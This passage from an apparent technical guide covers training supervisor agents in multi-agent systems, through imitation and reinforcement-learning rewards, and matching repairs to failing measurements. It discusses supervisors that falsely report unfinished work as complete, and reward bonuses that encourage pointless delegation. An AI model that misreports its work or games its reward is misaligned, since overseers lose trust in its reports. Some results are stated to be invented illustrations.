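2. Otherwise, a trained version of Llama-3-8B reads the current state and outputs the number of one agent.

The rules make about 35% of the decisions. To train the model to make the rest, the researchers had GPT-5-mini act as supervisor and kept only runs that ended in a valid plan. They expanded about 200 such runs into 5,000 by rewording requests and renaming objects, then used a judge model to remove runs with poor intermediate steps. The remaining 2,000 runs provided 12,000 to 15,000 training decisions. Training took about six hours on eight GPUs.

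| Benchmark family | Supervisor | Valid plans | Model calls per task | Supervision cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PlanBench | GPT-5-mini | 91.6% | 4.8 | $0.18 |
| | Gemini 3 Flash | 97.8% | 3.7 | $0.06 |
| | HALO | 94.9% | 2.2 | $0.004 |
| Natural Plan | GPT-5-mini | 51.5% | 6.8 | $0.22 |
| | Gemini 3 Flash | 91.7% | 5.4 | $0.08 |
| | HALO | 88.8% | 3.2 | $0.004 |

(On a third family of classical planning puzzles, HALO reached 95.8% and GPT-5-mini 93.0%.)

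HALO cost about 45 times less than GPT-5-mini and 15 times less than Gemini 3 Flash, and made roughly 40% to 54% fewer model calls. The cost figures cover only the supervisor's decisions, so the total saving is smaller once the repair agents' calls are included. Both the rules and the model differed in this comparison, so it doesn't show how much each contributed.

The success rate can include plans that solve the wrong problem. The checking program tests each plan against a formal problem that the agents wrote themselves, and they may have misread the request. A completion check in another system has the same weakness if the supervisor writes its own list of required subtasks.

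When Mangannavar and colleagues left four of the 11 planning domains out of the training data, success on those four stayed within about 5 to 8 percentage points of the usual rates. It fell most in the domains whose vocabulary differed most from the training examples. A company that adds new kinds of work will therefore probably need to retrain such a supervisor.

The method needs a reliable way to tell good runs from bad. A company could use its answer keys and completion checks, but checking only the finished state isn't enough, because a run that calls payroll twice and leaks the tax number to IT can still end with the correct records. A supervisor trained on that run would learn both faults. The developer should keep only runs that also pass the tests for repeated calls, leaks and omissions.

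### Training a supervisor by reinforcement learning

Imitation limits a supervisor to the kinds of decision another model already made, whereas reinforcement learning can lead it to new ones. *Uno-Orchestra* (Cui, Xie and colleagues, 2026) used both to train a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, as a supervisor. At each turn, the supervisor either answers, which ends the run, or writes a plan. The plan lists the subtasks and their dependencies, and assigns each subtask a worker model and a type of action, such as running code, so the supervisor learns to split tasks and delegate them at the same time.

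It first learned from 61,201 runs by a stronger supervisor that had ended in correct answers. It then practised on 2,976 questions that this stronger supervisor had failed. The main reward was

R = b × [(1 − α) + α(1 − c)] + (1 − b) × S,

where b is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, c is the cost of the run on a scale from 0 to 1, and S is a small reward of at most 0.1 for a properly formatted plan. With α = 0.1, a correct answer earns between 0.9 and 1, depending on its cost, while a wrong one earns at most 0.1. The supervisor therefore can't score well by giving cheap wrong answers.

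| Stage of training | Average accuracy on 13 benchmarks | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 48.1% | $0.18 |
| After imitation | 61.3% | $0.17 |
| After basic reinforcement learning | 74.5% | $0.16 |
| With branching practice runs | 76.0% | $0.17 |
| With separate credit for each turn | 77.0% | $0.10 |

Imitation and basic reinforcement learning each added about 13 points. Assigning credit to each turn separately added only one point but cut the cost by 41%. The best competing system, AgentOrchestra, averaged about 66% and cost $1.21 per question.

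The gains were uneven. On competition mathematics, Uno-Orchestra scored 66.5%, compared with 36.9% for the best of the four competitors shown in detail. On GAIA and on repairing real software, which are closer to a supervisor's usual work, it scored slightly below AgentOrchestra. Cui and colleagues list Claude Opus working alone as a baseline, but their main results table gives no score for it, so the table doesn't show whether the trained supervisor beat one of its own strongest workers.

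During training, the researchers identified the workers to the supervisor only by numbered labels. When they revealed the real model names to a version trained with basic reinforcement learning, accuracy rose by less than one point in each subject area, but the cost per question rose from $0.16 to $0.82. Hiding vendor names is an easy precaution for any supervisor that chooses among models.

*ParaManager*, another trained supervisor, puts agents and tools in one list of options, according to Zhang. It can therefore call a tool directly when creating a subagent would only add work. This could reduce the unnecessary delegation in the Minecraft tasks.

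**Training can introduce new failures.** Zhang describes the reward that the company Moonshot used for its Kimi agents:

reward = task result + λ₁ × parallel work + λ₂ × finished subtasks

The two bonuses encourage delegation in a supervisor that has not yet learned it, but they can also encourage pointless delegation. If λ₁ × parallel work adds 0.2, a correct answer scores 1.2 with several useless helpers and 1 without them. Moonshot therefore reduces both bonuses to zero during training. But as the bonuses shrink, the supervisor may stop delegating altogether, which Zhang calls serial collapse.

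A supervisor may also learn to send almost everything to one agent that is slightly better than average. In the company assistant, that agent could be the general assistant. A tester can detect this by comparing each specialist's share of the calls with its share in the answer keys. A third risk is that messages get longer if the reward comes from a judge that scores each one.

Zhang reviewed literature up to 4 May 2026 and found no method that explicitly trained the decision to stop. He suggests adding a stop action and setting the reward to the value of the result minus the cost of getting it. Uno-Orchestra comes close, since answering ends the run and the reward includes cost. Its main results cover accuracy and cost but don't separate early from late stopping, so they don't show how well it learned when to stop.

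For most companies, training is a later step because it needs many checked runs, simulated systems in which the supervisor can safely make mistakes, and a reward that covers every important fault. Uno-Orchestra's reward would not penalise a leaked tax number, because the final answer could still be correct.

**Using a stronger model is simpler, but the developer has to choose which one to replace.** In web research tests by Kim and colleagues, teams with a weak supervisor and strong specialists did better than teams with a strong supervisor and weak specialists, for all three vendors. So replacing the specialists' model first may help when they do most of the difficult work, but it won't help if the supervisor never calls them.

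### Matching the repair to the measurement

The first column of the table lists the measurement that failed. The second gives the easiest repair that addresses the likely cause, and the last two show how that repair could make something else worse.

| Failing measurement | First repair to try | Likely side effect | Measurement that would reveal it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low recall, with the right specialist missing from the shortlist | Improve the search or lengthen the shortlist | More confusion between similar specialists | Precision by call |
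| Low precision, with the right specialist available | Rewrite overlapping descriptions | Requests move away from another specialist | Recall for each specialist |
| Low coverage of the request by the subtasks | Check the split before work starts | The check rejects sound splits | False alarms on splits known to be sound |
| Calls in the wrong order | Hold each call until the results it needs arrive | Runs become slower or get stuck | Running time and runs ended by a limit |
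| Leaks in handoff instructions | Filter each instruction by recipient | The filter removes needed facts | Required coverage |
| Omissions in handoff instructions | Require fixed fields for each specialist | The supervisor invents values to fill them | Share of values that match the key |
| Repeated calls | Return the stored result if nothing has changed | The software blocks useful retries | Success after a planted timeout |
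| High false-report rate | Add a completion check | Finished runs continue or end as "unverified" | Missed-report rate and calls after completion |
| Late termination | End the run once the completion check passes | Runs end early if the check leaves out a requirement | Finished state in the company's systems |
| Success no better than with a single agent | Remove the supervisor | One agent gains access to all the data | Use of data each tool should not receive |

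The original faulty Berlin run fails several of these measurements, so the developer has to choose what to repair first. The replays pointed to the decision to finish without calling travel, which also accounts for three of the four omissions. The first repair should therefore be a completion check that requires a ticket in the travel system.

Suppose the check makes the supervisor call travel with all three facts it needs. The developer then adds a form for IT, with a required moving date and no field for a tax number, and finally a check for duplicate calls. If each repair works as intended, the scores change like this:

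| | Faulty run | With completion check | With IT form as well | With duplicate check as well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist recall | 2/3 | 3/3 | 3/3 | 3/3 |
| Precision by call | 2/3 | 3/4 | 3/4 | 3/3 |
| Required coverage | 5/9 | 8/9 | 9/9 | 9/9 |
| Leaks | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Net match | 0 | 0.67 | 1 | 1 |

The first repair raises coverage from 5/9 to 8/9 without rewording any existing instruction. It doesn't fix the leak, though, and the developer may decide to fix that first for privacy reasons.

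One corrected run says little about side effects, so the tester repeats the 200 runs used earlier to measure false and missed reports. These are invented results with only the completion check added:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Runs with complete work | 120 | 170 |
| False reports | 48 of 80 unfinished runs (60%) | 3 of 30 (10%) |
| Missed reports | 18 of 120 complete runs (15%) | 34 of 170 (20%) |
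| Runs with two train tickets | 0 | 6 |

The check works well overall, but the missed-report rate has risen and six runs ended with a second ticket. Both problems could come from the check rejecting valid tickets, for example over a station name, so the tester should read the 34 runs with missed reports. The duplicate tickets are more urgent because they cost money, and a request identifier would prevent them even when the check is wrong.
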